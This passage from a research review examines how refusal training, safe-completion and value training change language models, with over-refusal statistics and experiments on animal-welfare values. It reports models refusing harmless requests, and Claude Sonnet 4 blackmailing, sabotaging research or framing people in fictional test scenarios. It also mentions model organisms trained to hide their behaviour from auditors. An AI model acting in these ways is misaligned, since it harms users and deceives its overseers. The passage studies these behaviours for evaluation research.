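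This improvement was limited to the topic being trained. In another comparison, adding harmless political requests cut refusals of such requests from 53.0% to 4.6% but left refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts at 13.2%. Similarly, in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, refusals of harmless political requests fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts went from 18.0% to 19.2%. Reluctance about a topic (β in the log-odds model) and general refusal propensity (α) can therefore change separately, as the model assumes.

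A model could also learn to refuse prompts of a certain length. The researchers controlled for this by setting target lengths from two words to more than 15. Training on these prompts produced more political refusals at every length than training on prompts of uncontrolled length, with the largest gap for prompts of two to eight words. But the researchers also wrote the two sets by different methods, so length may not explain the whole gap.

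The study can't establish whether the model gives weight to the harm of manipulation, because all its tests involve refusals. The model may have learned a narrow rule about wording instead. In both prompt pairs the paper prints, the harmless version begins with "What" and the harmful one asks the model to advocate something or write an argument.

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, found that reducing refusals in one domain also reduced them in others, by widely varying amounts.

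### Training on reasons without a refusal

The wording of the training replies can affect general refusal propensity even if the requests stay the same. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split safety replies into a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the explanation that follows. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples whose replies contained the stock refusal, the explanation or both.

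The table gives refusal rates for two of the models on AdvBench's harmful prompts and XSTest's harmless ones, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates. Partial answers to harmless prompts count as refusals.

| Model and training replies | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal and explanation | 98% | 61% | 1.77 | −1.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explanation only | 98% | 29% | 2.61 | −0.75 |
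| Mistral 7B, refusal and explanation | 99% | 51% | 2.30 | −1.18 |
| Mistral 7B, explanation only | 96% | 25% | 2.43 | −0.54 |

Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals make it harder for models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama's results fit this, but Mistral's sensitivity (d′) hardly changed and its threshold rose a lot. Llama's sensitivity also didn't improve on the study's other two test sets (1.83 with stock refusals and explanations, 1.81 with explanations only). Removing the stock refusal clearly made the models less ready to refuse, but the evidence that it made them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones is mixed.

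Safety stayed about the same on four benchmarks of adversarial prompts, where Llama complied with 20% of harmful requests after training on explanations only and 21% after training on both parts. Safety got slightly worse on one set of direct requests, where compliance rose from 2% to 6%.

The explanations worked better when they named the requested action. Llama then fully answered 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 66% when the explanations used general phrases like "such a request". Perhaps a specific explanation ties the refusal more closely to the harm.

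Kim and Kim deliberately created narrow refusal rules for five words, including "shoot" and "steal". For each word, they added the stock refusal only to training replies for requests that contained it. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the share of "steal" questions it answered didn't change. The effect wasn't always limited to the chosen word. Answers to harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 36% when the chosen word was "money", but they also fell to 42% when it was any of the other four. There were only 50 questions per word, so the difference between 36% and 42% is three replies.

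A model trained only on explanations may also turn down a request without explicitly refusing. When asked how to blow up a house, Llama replied that doing so was illegal and dangerous. Checking responses against a list of refusal phrases could easily miss this one.

### How safe-completion training weakens refusal counts

Safe-completion training rewards models for giving whatever help is safe. Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one trained to either comply or refuse and the other trained with safe-completion. The versions had the same architecture and amount of safety training, and the rest of their training data was the same.

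Yuan and colleagues tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. The safe-completion version was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. A flat refusal scores 1 on this scale, and a reply with useful alternatives can score 3.

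In a separate evaluation, people compared the two versions' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, and 87% of those from the version trained to refuse. They judged the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The comparison is well controlled, but it may not isolate the effect of the reward. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour, basing it on whether a reply would meaningfully help someone do harm rather than on whether the request sought such help. The safe-completion version may have learned the new policy along with the new style of reply.

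A model can refuse less often than before while withholding dangerous detail just as reliably. In signal detection terms, such a model has two thresholds, a lower one for limiting its answer and a higher one for refusing outright. Suppose it limits or refuses 70% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, but refuses outright only 20% and 1%. The criterion c is 0.38 if researchers count limited answers as refusals and 1.58 if they count only outright refusals, so the second rule makes the model look far less inclined to refuse even though its behaviour is the same.

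Researchers should report limited answers (safe completions) separately. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) did this for models that accept images and found few such answers. Models in the GPT-5 family had the highest rate, at 7.9% on average.

A separate count still wouldn't show that the model holds a value, since a policy could also lead it to give the farmer only general remarks. Researchers would have to check whether the remarks change as the crowding gets worse.

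### Teaching a model why

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied what models do rather than what they decline to discuss. They placed models in fictional scenarios where a model could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of runs on average.

Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then collected new replies using instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets of examples, but it explained its decisions in ethical terms more often in the new set. Training on the new set reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

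The model did about as well after training on conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, though these resembled the test much less. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the result from about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. A narrow rule against blackmail wouldn't explain why training on advice improved the model's own behavior.

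The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. The rewriting may have changed more than the reasons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

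General refusal propensity probably explains less here than in the political experiment, but it could still matter, because a model that does nothing also avoids blackmail. Replacing the harmful action in these scenarios with a legitimate one would show whether training had made the model more passive. The constitution also covers many values, so these results support a broad change in character rather than a commitment in one domain.

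### Training a concern for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh tried to instil a single value through midtraining, which continues the text-prediction stage of training on selected documents. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand AI-written documents that presented attention to animal welfare as part of competent work. None of the documents said the model should care about animals. They trained a control model on similar documents about urban density.

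The animal-trained model scored 55.7% on ANIMA, the test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 44.8% for the control. Higher refusal propensity can't explain this, because ANIMA penalizes refusals. The animal-trained model also scored higher on a short test of compassion towards humans, although the training documents never mentioned them. Its resistance to adversarial requests for harmful content didn't change significantly, but the researchers ran that test only once per model and didn't measure over-refusal. These results fit general compassion better than a rule or commitment specific to animals.

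The advantage of training on documents faded after further training on unrelated chat. Before the chat training, a model trained on documents scored 76.8% on ANIMA, and a model trained on questions and answers about animals scored 40.4%. After 5,000 chat examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The question-and-answer model improved without new material about animals, so part of an ANIMA score must reflect skill at answering questions.

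That skill complicates a follow-up by Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*. They gave an animal-trained Llama 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness or coding, then tested it on ANIMA and on MORU, the companion test without animals:

| Later training | ANIMA, English | MORU, English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| Helpfulness | 35.7% | 46.4% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 71.9% |
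| Gap between coding and helpfulness | 29.5 points | 25.5 points |

Seawell and colleagues conclude that helpfulness training erodes compassion for animals, but only four points of the gap are specific to animals, because the gap on MORU is almost as large. The helpfulness-trained model also lost 33 points on ANIMA's control questions, which don't concern sentient beings, so its answers may simply have become worse or shorter. The study didn't put a Llama without the animal documents through the same later training. If that model's score fell equally far, the decline wouldn't show that the trained value had eroded.

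### Testing the measures on models with known values

Researchers usually can't tell whether a measure of a model's values is right, because nobody knows the model's true values. They can partly test the measure on a model trained to behave in a known way, called a "model organism". *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses models trained to please a particular authority to check that its method identifies that authority, before applying the method to other models.

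The same approach could test measures of moral commitments. Suppose researchers train four copies of one model and get these invented results:

| What the training targeted | Harmful animal requests refused | Excess over other domains, log-odds | Extra weekly cost accepted for ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing more of everything | 90% | 0.1 | €0 |
| Refusing requests about cockfighting | 85% | 1.5 | €0 |
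| Giving weight to animals | 70% | 1.2 | €40 |
| Nothing in particular | 50% | 0 | €0 |

The raw refusal rate ranks the wrong model first. The comparison with other domains accounts for general caution but can't distinguish the cockfighting rule from concern for animals. Only the ventilation test identifies the right model. Researchers could also run factor analysis on many such copies, or check whether a direction for harm to birds is stronger in the copy trained to give weight to animals.

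*AuditBench* (2026) already provides suitable models, with trained-in behaviours, for comparing auditing tools. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) retrained four of its 16 behaviours, including strong concern for animal welfare. Some versions are also trained to make their behaviour harder to discover, which would make them a demanding test for any measure.

According to *How to train your model organism* (2026), a model organism should show the target behaviour reliably and remain about as capable as the original model. Otherwise, a measure might detect the damage from training rather than the value.

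Researchers know what they trained a model on, but the model may have learned something different. López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model on political refusals, and it then refused most harmless prompts on other subjects. Before using a model as a standard for validating a measure, researchers should confirm the model's behaviour with tests independent of that measure.

### From small models to frontier models

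Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and changed them with a short final round of training. Frontier models are much larger and go through many more stages of training. A value a developer builds over those stages may be harder to detect than one researchers add at the end, and it may spread differently. In the animal experiments, the advantage faded, which also suggests that a value present after one stage may look different after the next.

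The training method may matter as much as size. Hunter and colleagues found fairly similar patterns of spread across three models trained on example answers, the largest with 120 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.71). The patterns differed more between this method and reinforcement learning, even within the same model (0.42). Frontier developers use both methods. Results can also differ between models of similar size. After the same training on political refusals, Qwen3-8B refused 83% of the harmful political requests, while the DeepSeek model refused 56%.

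Kutasov and colleagues worked with much more capable models, and Anthropic has used their techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Even so, the researchers say they have no systematic evidence about how the techniques scale.

Developers could get more direct evidence by training matched versions of their own models, as OpenAI did for safe-completion. They could train one version on documents about animal welfare and the other on similar documents about a different topic. Researchers could then run the full set of tests on both versions, including harmless requests, requests from unrelated domains, and choices where refusing isn't an option.
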